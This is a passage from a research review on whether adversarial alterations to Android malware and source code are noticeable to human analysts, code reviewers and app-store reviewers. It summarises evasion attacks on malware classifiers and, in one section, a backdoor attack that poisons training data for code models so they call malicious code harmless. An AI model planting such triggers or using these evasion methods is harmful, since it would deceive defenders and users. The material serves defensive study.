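Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, trained neural networks on Drebin's collection of apps, then attacked the networks by changing only the manifests of malicious apps. At each step they added the manifest entry that most increased the network's "benign" output. They never removed anything, and they limited the number of changes. The networks classified up to 85% of the malicious apps as benign.

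A new line in the manifest is easy to add because it doesn't change the code or the app's behaviour, but nothing in the code corresponds to it. Pierazzi and colleagues criticised the attack for this reason, saying that a defender could easily detect and remove the unused permissions and the components without classes. In *EvadeDroid*, Bostani and Moonsamy (2021) made the same objection to Grosse and colleagues' attack, ADE and several others, and added that unused features make the altered apps less plausible. They were presenting their own transplantation attack, and they did not ask analysts about the unused entries.

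To check for unused permissions, a program needs a table of which API calls require which permission. It then compares the manifest with the calls in the code. Drebin already collects the necessary information, but it has no rule that treats unused permissions as suspicious.

The check cannot prove that a permission is unused. An app may make the relevant call from machine code that the tool does not read, or through a name that the app assembles while running. Unused permissions also have ordinary causes. Developers drop a feature and keep its permission, or copy a manifest from an older project. Build tools can also merge a library's permissions into the app's manifest, even if the app never uses the part of the library that needs them.

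An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that standard permissions are of limited use to an attacker who doesn't know Drebin's exact weights. The researchers first limited their changes to 104 features for permissions that Android itself defines. The altered apps evaded their stand-in model in 91% of cases but Drebin in only 9%. When the researchers could also add permissions that app developers had invented, for a total of 1,450 features, the rates rose to 97.7% for the stand-in and 74% for Drebin.

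The more successful version can leave permissions in the manifest that are named after unrelated apps. Such a name may look strange, but it doesn't sound dangerous, and an analyst who scans the list for access to messages or the microphone could easily skip it. Legitimate apps also request permissions from other developers' apps when they work with them, so the analyst would have to find out whether this app works with the one in the name.

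### Permissions that do not fit the app's purpose

Whether an app uses a permission is a separate question from whether the permission fits the app's purpose. A torch app that sends text messages uses its SMS permission, but the permission is out of scope. A messaging app may request access to the address book and never read it, even though that permission fits its purpose. An attacker can also make an unused permission look used by adding a call that requires it. A tool that compares the manifest with the code then finds no mismatch, and the permission can be recognised as out of place only by comparing it with the app's purpose.

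In Scano and colleagues' example of their own manifest changes, their tool made a launcher app request the SEND_SMS permission and declare that it uses audio hardware. The permission is probably both unused and out of place in a launcher. A program could report that no code was added with the request, but someone has to know what a launcher is for to judge whether it should need to send messages.

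An app's description is the obvious place to look for why it needs a permission, and WHYPER, which Pandita and colleagues presented in 2013, was an early tool to automate the search. It used language analysis to find sentences that explain why an app needs access to contacts, the calendar or audio recording. It identified the objects and actions associated with each permission from Android's documentation, so it could connect a sentence about sharing something with friends to the address book even if the word "contacts" was absent. If no sentence explained a permission, a reviewer could take a closer look.

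CHABADA, which Gorla and colleagues presented in 2014, grouped apps whose descriptions covered similar topics, then looked for apps whose sensitive API calls were unusual for their group. A weather app that sends text messages would stand out among weather apps, though the same calls would be normal among messaging apps.

The two methods fail in different situations. WHYPER can find a harmless permission unexplained, because many honest descriptions are short and don't mention every function. CHABADA doesn't need an explicit sentence, but it can flag an honest app that does something new for its group and miss bad behaviour that is common in the group. Neither method shows whether an unexpected function was in the app from the start or was added by someone who altered it. The attacker may also write the description and use it to justify a permission. For example, a torch app's description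 could explain its SMS permission by offering to "text your location in an emergency". A current language model could make the comparison without a specially prepared vocabulary, but it would have the same problem if it treated the description as true.

### How much an odd permission proves

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that 1% of torch apps are altered, and that 30% of the altered ones and 2% of the genuine ones request SMS access. Among 10,000 torch apps, 100 are then altered, and 30 of these make the request. Of the 9,900 genuine apps, 198 make it too. The probability that an app with the request is altered is therefore

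30 / (30 + 198) ≈ 0.13

The request raises the probability from 1% to about 13%. This is a good reason to inspect the app, but about 87% of the apps an analyst opened for this reason would be genuine. Pierazzi and colleagues similarly point out that if any single unusual statistic were enough to identify malware, very simple rules could replace a detector.

The result depends heavily on how common the sign is among genuine apps. If 10% of genuine torch apps requested SMS access, perhaps because a popular advertising library did so, the probability would be only about 3%. The absence of a request is also weak evidence that an app is genuine. In the original example, 70 of the 100 altered apps do not request SMS access, so an analyst who trusted every torch app without the permission would miss those 70.

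The calculation also doesn't show who added the permission or why. Drebin gives SEND_SMS a positive weight in the FakeInstaller family, so an attacker trying to evade Drebin has no reason to add it. In a real torch app, the permission would more likely belong to the malicious function that the attacker is trying to hide. To evade detection, the attacker would add permissions that Drebin associates with benign apps, and those may not alarm anyone.

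An analyst who finds a second mark can be more confident that an app was altered, but how much more depends on whether the two marks have a common cause. Suppose the torch app also declares a screen with no code behind it, and that this too is 15 times as common among altered apps as among genuine ones. If the marks occurred independently within each group, the probability of alteration would rise to about 69%. But they may well not be independent, because a developer who builds a torch app from an old project can leave behind both the SMS permission and the entry for a deleted screen. An analyst who treats the marks as independent would then be too confident that the app was altered.

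## Experiments in which programmers judge altered source code

The researchers who described repeated calls, empty screens and unused permissions already knew which code the attacker had added. Several experiments have instead put altered code in front of programmers who had no part in altering it, using source code with its names intact rather than compiled apps. In some, participants had to find the change themselves. In others, the experimenters pointed it out and asked whether it looked natural. The two tasks can give different results for the same code, because a programmer may find a change very odd when it is highlighted but never come across it in a whole program.

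### Telling altered files from originals

Software can predict who wrote source code from habits such as a preference for one kind of loop. Quiring, Maier and Rieck built an attack that rewrites a program until such software attributes it to the wrong author, described in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019). The attack may turn a for loop into a while loop, give a type a new name, or replace a C++ output command with its older C equivalent. On code by 204 entrants to Google's Code Jam programming competition, it reduced the accuracy of two attribution methods from over 88% to 1%.

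A programmer might use the attack to stay anonymous or to blame somebody else. Blaming somebody else works only if the file doesn't look altered, so Quiring and colleagues ruled out junk code and any syntax that normal developers would avoid. They then tested whether 15 people could tell which files had been modified. Each participant received nine solutions to the same competition problem, each by a different author. Three were unmodified examples for reference. The participant had to label the other six as original or modified, knowing that three were modified.

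On average, the participants labelled 60% of the files correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The 4 undergraduates averaged 66.7%, the 6 graduate students 55.6% and the 5 professional computer scientists 60.0%. These groups are too small to show whether experience helps. If one undergraduate had mixed up one more modified file with an original, the undergraduates' average would have fallen by about 8 percentage points.

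Quiring and colleagues describe 60% accuracy as only marginally better than guessing and conclude that the changes are hard to recognise. The data fit this conclusion, but they also fit a modest ability to spot the changes. If every participant labelled exactly three files as modified, the published averages and standard deviations imply that two people got all six files right, eight got four right and five got two right. In that case, they found 27 of the 45 modified files in total, while guessers would find 22.5 on average. Guessers would do at least this well about 6% of the time. With only 15 participants, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 48% to 72%.

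Several participants mistook unused type definitions or inconsistent use of operators for modifications. Honest programmers also leave such oddities in their code, just as they leave unused permissions in a manifest.

The task was easier than most real inspections because the participants knew that half of the files were modified. They flagged 60% of the modified files and, under the same assumption about their labels, 40% of the originals. Suppose that a reviewer flags files at these rates in a collection where only 1% are modified. The probability that a flagged file is modified is then

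(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 0.015

The reviewer would be wrong about more than 98% of the flagged files.

This experiment nevertheless comes close to testing plausibility as Pierazzi and colleagues define it. Without seeing an earlier version of a file, participants had to decide whether it looked unmodified. This made their task more like a malware analyst's than that of a code reviewer with a list of changes. However, they had much less to read than an analyst would, since the competition files averaged 74 lines.

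### Rating a change that is already highlighted

Later experiments have often shown participants the change and asked their opinion of it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* to evaluate ALERT, an attack that misleads models of source code by renaming variables. A language model trained on code proposes names that fit the surrounding lines, and ALERT keeps the ones it calculates to be closest to the original name. An older attack, MHM, picks names at random from a fixed collection. In one example, a function checks whether a buffer is empty, and ALERT renames its variable from "buffer" to "queue", while MHM renames it to "qmp_async_cmd_handler".

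Four programmers with at least four years' experience rated changes to 100 C snippets. They compared each original with versions altered by ALERT, by MHM, and by a variant of MHM that could use only ALERT's names. The renamed variables were highlighted, and the programmers did not know which attack produced which version. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning".

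In the paper's results section, ALERT scores close to 4 on average and MHM scores 1.86, while the introduction gives 3.95 and 2.18. The gap is wide either way. The restricted variant of MHM scored only slightly lower than ALERT, so most of the improvement comes from the choice of names, and ALERT's method of searching for a successful combination adds little.

It is harder to say what a score of 4 means. The raters saw no names that a developer had changed for ordinary reasons, so it is unknown whether such a change would have scored 4 or 5. The statement also combines two judgments, so a rater who considers "queue" a natural name but thinks that a queue is not quite the same as a buffer has to express both opinions in one number. Yang and colleagues also chose only snippets of up to 200 tokens (words and symbols) that all three attacks had altered successfully, to spare the raters and keep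 the comparison fair. The scores therefore apply to short pieces of code.

*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) used the same design to evaluate CODA, an attack that changes code structure as well as names. The four raters had at least five years' experience and judged 450 pairs of snippets. Each pair contained an original and a version altered by one of three attacks, with 10 originals for each of 15 combinations of task and model. CODA and ALERT both averaged around 4.50, and CARROT, an earlier attack, averaged 2.94.

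ALERT's score rose by about half a point between the two studies, presumably because the raters and the code were different. Scores for different attacks are therefore comparable only when the same people rated them on the same code.

To explain why natural names matter, Yang and colleagues cite a report that the Eclipse and Mozilla projects rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or broken coding conventions. A reviewer can reject a patch for its names without suspecting an attack, but an attacker who submitted it still fails to get the code into the project.

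### What developers mean by "natural"

Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, asked developers what makes a change natural before asking anyone to rate changes. They wanted to test automatic bug-repair tools, not to study attackers. They rewrote buggy code without changing its behaviour to see whether the tools still repaired it. Such a test is a poor guide to everyday use if no developer would write the altered code.

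Le-Cong and colleagues began by interviewing four senior developers and researchers for about 25 minutes each. Three of the four were unsure what "naturalness" meant. The interviews gave Le-Cong's team 20 properties that might matter, such as the meaning of variable names and the complexity of the control flow, which the team sorted into four groups. They kept the two groups that every interviewee supported, readability and coding conventions, and discarded appropriateness and the use of resources at runtime, which only one interviewee had mentioned. They then defined a change as unnatural if it makes the original code less readable or breaks its conventions.

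Ten other developers, with one to seven years' experience, then judged changes to real bugs in Java projects. Five of them judged each change. They saw the original and altered code with the differences marked, could consult the surrounding file and project, and answered one question about readability and one about conventions. If a participant agreed even weakly that the change harmed readability or violated conventions, that counted as a vote for "unnatural". Participants spent an average of 15 seconds on a changed name and 18 seconds on a changed statement. The whole assessment took about 60 working hours and cost around 800 US dollars, so the researchers also tried an automatic metric.

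A change counted as natural or unnatural only if at least four of its five raters agreed. By this rule, 58.8% of the changes were natural and 19.3% were unnatural, and the raters were divided on the rest.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of changes. The abstract gives 1,178 changes to 225 bugs, but the introduction gives 1,098 changes to 220 bugs. In one table, the counts for each kind of change add up to 1,178, although the printed total is 1,098. The results tables use 1,098 changes and list 58.4% as natural and 19.5% as unnatural. The slightly different percentages in the text correspond exactly to 693 and 227 changes out of 1,178, so the researchers probably revised their data without updating every number. The overall result is almost the same with either total.

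The kind of change made a much larger difference. The following counts come from the version with 1,098 changes, and "divided" means a vote of three to two:

| What changed | Natural | Unnatural | Divided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 521 (61%) | 136 (16%) | 197 (23%) | 854 |
| Expressions | 94 (67%) | 10 (7%) | 36 (26%) | 140 |
| Statements | 26 (25%) | 68 (65%) | 10 (10%) | 104 |

Changes to statements rearrange the structure of the code. In one example, the researchers reversed the condition of an if statement and swapped its two branches, which moved a readable chain of alternatives into a nested block. Four of the five raters said that this made the code harder to read. A tiny change can also look unnatural. In a function with two variables called u and v, renaming v to V broke the convention that variable names begin with a lowercase letter. The survey covered 18 kinds of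 change, and this one came from ALERT's renaming method, which is designed to produce natural names but sometimes fails to.

### How far the raters agreed

According to the abstract, the participants agreed strongly. The body of the paper calls their agreement fair, on the basis of a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32. This statistic corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

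Here P is the probability that two randomly chosen raters of the same change gave the same verdict, and Pₑ is the probability that two unrelated verdicts match. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

The paper's vote counts give P ≈ 0.688. About 35.2% of all individual verdicts were "unnatural", so two unrelated verdicts match with probability

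Pₑ = 0.352² + 0.648² ≈ 0.544

and therefore κ = (0.688 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544) ≈ 0.32.

The claim of strong agreement presumably refers to the 78% of changes on which at least four of the five raters gave the same verdict. This figure exaggerates their agreement, because at least four would have agreed on about 48% of the changes even if they had all voted at random with the same overall share of "unnatural" votes.

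The result also depends on how many raters had to agree before a change counted as unnatural. The raters were divided on 243 changes, and on 227 of those they voted three to two for "unnatural". If a simple majority had been enough, about 40% of all changes would have counted as unnatural instead of 19%.

Some disagreement is probably unavoidable, since developers differ in what they find readable. Le-Cong and colleagues point out that participants took about 1.3 seconds longer over the disputed changes, which suggests that they were not answering at random. However, the researchers rate the effect as very small.

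### Natural for whom?

In *NATGVD*, Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that people judged similar changes far more favourably. Their attack rewrites code containing a security flaw so that an automatic detector misses the flaw. Among other things, it converts between for and while loops, reverses conditions and splits compound conditions into nested ones. They report that participants in their user study consistently found the altered code natural.

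Le-Cong and colleagues' survey also included reversed and split conditions, among the statement changes that did so badly there. Different standards may explain much of the contrast. Rath and colleagues regard code as natural if an average developer has a reasonable chance of producing it. A participant can easily think that a colleague might have written a certain nested condition, which counts towards naturalness under that standard, and also think that it reads worse than the original, which counts against naturalness under Le-Cong and colleagues' standard.

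The question about the average developer is more relevant to whether a program looks manipulated. Honest developers often write code that is hard to read, and a reviewer who complains about it doesn't usually suspect an attack. The questions in Le-Cong and colleagues' survey also require comparison with the original, so a person who has only the altered program can't answer them.

Neither study had people rate the insertions typical of attacks on malware detectors. Le-Cong and colleagues left out a change that adds an unused string because they wanted only changes that affected the buggy lines. Rath and colleagues avoided dead code, reasoning that people and analysis tools can easily identify it. That assumption is reasonable, but they did not test it.

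### Searching for hidden changes

A separate experiment, reported in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), did include dead code, and its participants had to find it unaided. The team, which includes everyone who developed ALERT, studied attacks on the code a model learns from. The attacker publishes altered functions in the hope that a developer will collect them as training data. Each function contains a trigger and is paired with an output the attacker has chosen. A model trained on enough of these pairs produces that output whenever the trigger appears in its input. For example, it might describe malicious code as harmless.

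A developer who finds the altered functions can delete them before training, so it matters whether people can spot the triggers. The experiment compared three kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger is the same piece of dead code in every altered function. A grammar trigger is also dead code, but a set of rules generates a different piece each time. The researchers' own attack, AFRAIDOOR, renames variables instead of adding code, and the new names differ between functions.

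Three software engineers with at least four years' experience of Python searched 375 samples for each kind of trigger. They knew what data poisoning was, but not what the triggers looked like. The averages were as follows:

| Trigger | Altered samples found | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 100% | 44 minutes |
| Varying dead code | 88.89% | 67 minutes |
| AFRAIDOOR's renamed variables | 4.45% | 126 minutes |

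Afterwards, the engineers explained how they had searched. One was skimming the samples with the fixed trigger when an exception-handling statement looked familiar. The engineer found that it had occurred three times in the code read so far, then used the code editor's search to find the remaining copies. Another said that searching in the editor did not work for the varying dead code, so he had to reread the samples and look for similar pieces. With AFRAIDOOR, one engineer found no common pattern and ended up marking whatever code looked messy.

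Repetition across samples was therefore an important clue. An analyst who has many apps altered by the same attacker's tool can use it much as these engineers did, but with a single app, repetition helps only if the tool has left the same mark in several places.

The experiment is good evidence that programmers can find dead code inserted in readable functions if they are looking for it. But it involved only three people and two simple kinds of insertion, neither of which used code that an attacker had picked from a real program to blend in. Code transplanted from a genuine app could be much harder to recognise.

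The engineers' results for AFRAIDOOR were even worse than the table suggests. Their detection rates of 0%, 6.67% and 6.67% mean that they found none, one and one of the 15 altered samples. Yang and colleagues also report an average false positive rate of 97%, which they define as the share of normal samples that a participant wrongly flagged. Taken literally, this would mean that the engineers flagged nearly all the normal samples and still missed nearly all the altered ones. The figures make more sense as the share of flagged samples that were normal. On that reading, two of the engineers flagged 20 and 23 samples, and each was right about one. Someone who picked 20 of the 375 samples at random would find 0.8 altered ones on average, so the engineers did about as well as chance.

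The researchers report statistically significant differences in detection and time (p < 0.01), but it is unclear how they calculated the p-values. There are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so a rank test with one result per engineer and trigger can't produce a p-value much below 0.05. The difference between finding every altered sample and finding almost none is striking even without a test, but three engineers are too few to show how well programmers in general would do.

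### A natural change can be conspicuous, and an odd one can stay hidden

The engineers' search shows why a naturalness rating can't replace a detection test. AFRAIDOOR chooses new names for their effect on a model, without considering how natural they look. Raters who had the names highlighted for them might well have found some as odd as MHM's. The engineers missed them because source code contains many mediocre names and nothing drew attention to these. An exception-handling statement, by contrast, is ordinary in a program, but the engineer recognised it as a trigger because the same one kept appearing.

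A high rating is still useful to an attacker who expects a code review, where the reviewer has a list of the changed lines, much like participants in the rating experiments. It is less informative about an analyst, who first has to find the change. An experimenter could measure both whether people find the changes and how they rate them by having them search a mixture of altered and unaltered programs, without telling them how many were altered, and then showing them each change and asking for a rating. The experiment by Quiring and colleagues and the one on hidden triggers had people sort altered code from unaltered code, but neither collected ratings.

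### Source code and decompiled apps

Source code is easier to judge than decompiled code because its names and comments are intact. An irrelevant statement stands out in a short function with meaningful names. Programmers who found 89% of the varying dead code in readable samples would probably find less in a decompiled app, but these experiments can't show how much less.

Many of the changes in these experiments would also disappear when a developer compiles the program. A released Android app normally does not contain the names of local variables, so an analyst could not tell whether someone had changed "buffer" to "queue". For loops and equivalent while loops compile to similar instructions, so decompiled code does not reliably show which one the developer wrote. We can therefore infer very little about malware from the high scores for ALERT and CODA. Added calls, permissions and manifest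 entries, however, remain in the finished app. Nobody in these experiments judged additions of that kind, apart from the dead code in the search for hidden triggers.

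## Studies of malware analysts and code reviewers at work

Most of the programmers in those experiments knew that somebody had changed the code, and all of them could read the source. Professional malware analysts usually have neither advantage, and they may have only seconds to look at a program.

### Judging programs from a sandbox report

A sandbox is a monitored environment in which an analyst can run a suspicious program safely. For *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) built an online game in which players judged 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and 9 benign, from sandbox reports. The researchers analysed 72 novices, all students, and 38 experts, most of whom worked in industry. They excluded players who hadn't made a serious attempt, such as those who answered without looking at any evidence.

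Each report began empty. Players could open up to 15 sections, covering details such as network traffic, the files the program read or wrote, and the text strings it contained, before labeling the program malicious or benign. A correct answer earned 20 points, minus one for each non-empty section opened, so players had a reason to stop as soon as they felt sure. They had an hour for all 20 programs.

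Of the 20 programs, the experts labelled an average of 16.1 correctly and the novices 13.7, where guessing would give 10. The experts were also faster, taking 29 minutes on average against the novices' 44. Nobody got all 20 right. The five experts who had worked in malware analysis for ten years or more each made two or three mistakes. About half of the experts made more mistakes than the number of programs they said they were unsure about, so they must have been confident in some of their wrong verdicts.

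On average, the experts mislabelled 1.7 of the 11 malicious programs (15%) and 2.3 of the 9 benign ones (26%). Most of them mistook a keyboard-shortcut tool, which the researchers had written, for malware. It intercepts keystrokes the same way some password-stealing programs do. Most also misjudged a component of the video game *Fallout 4*, possibly because games often use obfuscation that people associate with malware. Both programs looked harmful to most of the experts even though nobody had altered them to mislead a classifier.

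Experts and novices opened mostly the same sections, which suggests that the experts did better because of how they interpreted the evidence. One of the benign programs was WinDirStat, a tool that shows what is using disk space. Its report listed five antivirus detections and many file operations, which could suggest ransomware, but the program read files and never wrote any. Among players who opened the antivirus results, 82% of the experts recognised the tool as harmless, compared with a third of the novices.

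### Evidence that the experts left unopened

Aonzo and colleagues also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network on 21,944 sandbox reports. The random forest labelled 17 of the game's programs correctly and the neural network 16, about as many as the average expert, but both classifiers relied on different evidence from the experts. The table ranks the report sections by how much they contributed to each classifier's decisions and by how often the experts opened them. It leaves out antivirus results, which the classifiers did not receive.

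| Rank | Random forest | Neural network | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resources | Resources | Network traffic |
| 2 | Services | File sections | Processes |
| 3 | Header data | Network traffic | File operations |
| 4 | Network traffic | Libraries loaded | Signature |
| 5 | Signature | Header data | Registry changes |

Resources are the icons, menus and other data stored inside a program file. Both classifiers relied on them most, while the experts, who preferred to see what a program did, opened them least. An attacker who added harmless-looking resources to a malicious program would therefore be changing something that strongly influenced these classifiers but that hardly any of these experts looked at.

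Four of the malicious programs had oddities in the file itself that are common in malware. Most of the experts who labelled these programs correctly had never opened the section that contained the oddity:

| Oddity | Program | Correct experts who had not opened that section |
|---|---|---|
| Programs or large blocks of data among the resources | A dropper, which installs other malware | 96% |
| Random or unreadable text in the header | A downloader for a keylogger | 89% |
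| Non-standard names for sections of the file | A compressed copy of the spyware zbot | 91% |
| Invalid signature | Adware | 61% |

The scoring may have exaggerated this, because experts lost a point if they opened another section out of curiosity. They opened about four of the 15 sections per program. They might open more at work, where looking takes only time, although time is short there too.

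### Which files get an analyst's time

Analysts can inspect only a small part of the suspicious programs that antivirus companies collect. A typical company collects more than 350,000 a day, according to Aonzo and colleagues, who also cite a report by Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues that professionals often classify a sample in under 30 seconds. At 30 seconds each, 350,000 programs would take about 2,900 hours, or a full working day for some 365 analysts.

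In *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (2021), Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed 21 professional analysts from 18 companies about how they choose samples and what they do with them. Most examined between 5 and 20 samples a week, which would leave two to eight hours for each in a 40-hour week with no other duties.

Analysts commonly give low priority to variants of malware they already know. Automatic systems look for known text strings, web addresses and patterns of behaviour. A sample that matches gets a less extensive examination, while the rest stay in the queue. Ten of the 21 analysts said they prioritised newer malware, and one explained that malware often stops being useful to attackers within hours or days.

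Under this system, if an altered copy of known malware still matches its family, analysts may never examine it closely enough to come across the alteration. If the alteration has destroyed the match, the sample looks new and may get a thorough examination. An attacker who encrypts web addresses and disguises calls to get past a scanner may therefore draw closer human attention.

Analysts also differ in when they turn to the code. Eight followed the most common workflow, which relies mainly on running the sample and recording what it does. They often examine the code only if running the malware doesn't show its behaviour. One described running a sample first in a virtual machine, then on a physical computer, and disassembling it only if neither produced anything. Three others concentrated on the code and ran samples only occasionally.

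Analysts who rely mainly on running samples would see malware disguised with dead code behave as usual, so they would have no reason to read the code. An alteration that damages the malware could prompt them to read it, because these analysts turn to the code when a sample doesn't act as expected.

The interviews rely on what analysts remembered and were free to disclose. The analysts wanted to extract malicious behaviour, assign samples to families, write reports or track an attacker's methods. They could do all of these tasks well without asking, or noticing, whether somebody had altered a sample to fool a classifier.

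### How much code a reverse engineer reads

Reverse engineers work out how a compiled program functions without having its source code. Votipka and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, asked 16 of them to share their screens and retrace their examination of a recent program. Five analysed malware, and the others looked for security flaws. The original examinations had taken between several hours and several weeks.

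All 16 participants first tried to get an overview of the program, and 15 did so by listing its text strings and API calls. They then looked for familiar calls, constants and patterns in the parts that seemed relevant. Once they had a specific question, they usually answered it by running the program under controlled conditions. Nine read some code line by line when it was simple or the program was hard to run, but the researchers never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way.

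This order of work affects which alterations a person is likely to find. A list of calls and strings taken from the file can include those in dead code, so an inserted web address may be among the first things a reverse engineer sees. Whether they investigate it depends on how relevant it seems to the task. A transplanted settings screen that adds nothing striking to the list could easily go unread.

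Reverse engineers also have rules for what to skip. One malware analyst said, "If the function is cross-referenced 100 times, then I will avoid it." He assumed such a function was probably an error check added by the compiler. An empty method that an attacker's tool calls 800 times also meets his rule for skipping. Such repetition is obvious in a printed example, and it helped the engineers who searched many samples for hidden triggers, but it might lead this analyst to skip the method.

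Another participant, who looks for security flaws, described finding apparent infinite loops in decompiled code and concluding that the decompiler had made a mistake, because "in programming, no one does anything all that odd". This assumption is usually sensible, and he could check it against the disassembled code, but it can also lead a reverse engineer to notice a strange condition and blame the tool. Each example comes from a single participant, so the two show that such habits exist but not how common they are.

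Close reading takes far more time than most files get. *RE-mind* (2022) recorded 39 novices and 33 experts examining the disassembled code of two unfamiliar programs. The recordings total 16,325 minutes, nearly four hours per person. The experts in the sandbox game spent about a minute and a half on each program.

Tools can partly make up for the lack of time, if analysts have them. Botacin (2024) surveyed 21 professional malware analysts and found that decompilers were very popular, but that many solutions from the academic literature were still not widely used. A check for orphaned calls or for permissions that don't suit an app's description can't help an analyst whose tools don't include it.

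### Android reviewers and language-model assistants

Reviewers at app stores are just as short of time. *Natural Language Outlines for Code* (Shi, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2025) describes how reverse engineers review Android apps. Many apps have millions of lines of code and thousands of classes, and 50 lines make up only 0.005% of a million-line app. Program-analysis tools flag parts that may break the store's rules, and the engineers then read decompiled code to confirm or dismiss the suspicion.

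To decide whether an app is deceptive or malicious, the engineers must compare its code with its description, its screens and what users expect of it, so they may judge the same function differently in two apps. If an alteration adds a function unrelated to the app's purpose, it could stand out to an engineer who makes this comparison, but the engineer has to find the function first.

Shi and colleagues at Google tested whether a language model could help. They collected 80 decompiled functions of 24 to 99 lines. Reverse engineers had flagged half as suspicious, and the other half came from popular apps that the researchers assumed to be free of malware. For each function, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early model by current standards, produced a suspicion score from 0 to 3, a short summary, and an outline that explained the suspicious parts next to the code. Thirty professional Android reviewers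 rated the results, with three reviewers judging each function.

Twenty-six of the 30 reviewers called the outlines very or extremely helpful, and 95.4% of the individual ratings described the suspicion score as accurate. All 30 said the summaries helped them work faster. The ten most experienced reviewers were less convinced of other benefits. Six said the summaries helped their understanding, and five said the summaries increased their confidence. These are all opinions, and the researchers did not compare the reviewers' speed or accuracy with and without the tool.

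The model gave four of the 40 suspicious functions a score of 0. Shi and colleagues counted only two of these as errors, because all three reviewers had agreed with the model about the other two. In one of those two, an engineer had originally flagged a call that lists the apps running on the phone, but the surrounding code used the list only to find the name of the app's own process, which is harmless. The reviewers' agreement reasonably justifies correcting the label, though they had seen the model's explanation before they agreed. The case also shows that a single sensitive call can lead a professional to flag code that is harmless in context.

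An assistant of this kind could make some adversarial changes harder to notice. If the model scores a function 0, the assistant deliberately leaves its outline empty so that reviewers can concentrate on suspicious code. Code transplanted from a weather app is harmless, and a model that processes it as a single function could reasonably score it 0. Its only flaw is that it doesn't belong in the app, and a reviewer who follows the outlines would have little reason to open it.

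Some assistants also change the code before anyone reads about it. In *TraceRAG*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a system that decompiles an Android app, splits it into methods and has a language model describe each one. Another model then retrieves and analyses methods that might be malicious, and the system produces a report for a human reader. On 70 malicious and 30 benign apps, its verdict on whether an app was malware matched the original labels in 90% of cases, and in 96% after the researchers revised the labels using new antivirus scans and manual checks. The researchers also gave some reports to experts from Google's Android Security Team and say that the experts' evaluation confirmed the reports' practical use.

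Before writing the descriptions, the system asks a model to delete dead code, unreachable branches and pointless conditions. In an example from real malware that Zhang and colleagues published, one block runs only if the current week of the month is 656 or higher. Anyone reading that line would realise at once that somebody had tampered with the code or disguised it. The model removes this block and the other clutter, which makes the working code much easier to follow.

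Removing this clutter clearly helps an analyst who wants to know what the malware does, but it also removes the evidence that somebody altered the code. Cleaning can defeat an attack on a classifier, but it can also help the attacker by deleting odd conditions before a person can notice them. A tool could avoid this by showing the analyst what it had removed.

### Whether code reviewers notice a planted flaw

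Code reviewers have the changed lines marked for them, but they can still overlook problems in those lines. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, to review a code change that contained two security flaws. An error message disclosed sensitive information, and the code protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

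The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. The first received no instructions about security. The second had to look for security problems. The other two had the same task but also received a checklist, which was general for one group and tailored to this change and its flaws for the other.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the error message | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
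| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.) Neither checklist made a statistically significant difference beyond the instruction.

According to the abstract, the instruction made detection eight times as probable. This overstates the effect, because the figure is a ratio of odds. Eight of the 33 reviewers without the instruction found at least one flaw, and 84 of the 117 with it did. The odds ratio is therefore

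(84/33) / (8/25) ≈ 8

while the probability rose from 24% to 72%, which is a threefold increase. That is still a very large effect for one added instruction.

Reviewers who had missed the flaws often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the code's structure and readability. Others didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, and three said that finding such a problem was not their responsibility. In an earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and others showed participants a change that failed to check input from outside users. They report that many developers missed the flaw at first, but a significant portion of them found it on a second look, after learning that there was one.

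Years of professional experience had no significant effect on detection in the later experiment. Reviewers who spent longer were more likely to find the revealing error message, and those interrupted more often were less likely to, but neither factor had a significant effect for MD5. Reviewers who took longer may also have been more careful in other ways, so this doesn't prove that extra time would have helped the rest.

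Random assignment makes the effect of the instruction more convincing, but 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment never finished it. If people dropped out more often in one group than in another, the groups may have ended up different, though the researchers found no significant differences in experience or practice between the groups.

The instruction might help less with adversarial modifications than with security flaws. The flaws were in code that did something useful, whereas an attacker who wants to fool a classifier often adds code that does nothing useful. A reviewer checking structure and readability may well object to a pointless call, while one looking for security problems may dismiss it as harmless. What a reviewer is looking for could therefore make some changes easier to find and others harder.

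All four groups reviewed the same code, but 97% of the uninstructed reviewers missed the error message, compared with 54% of those who knew to look for security problems. Nobody could have calculated both figures from the code alone. The same must be true of plausibility, which also depends on how people respond to a program. Their response depends on what they are looking for, what they know and which parts of the program their tools show them, as well as how well the attacker has hidden the change.

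### Altered and unaltered malware side by side

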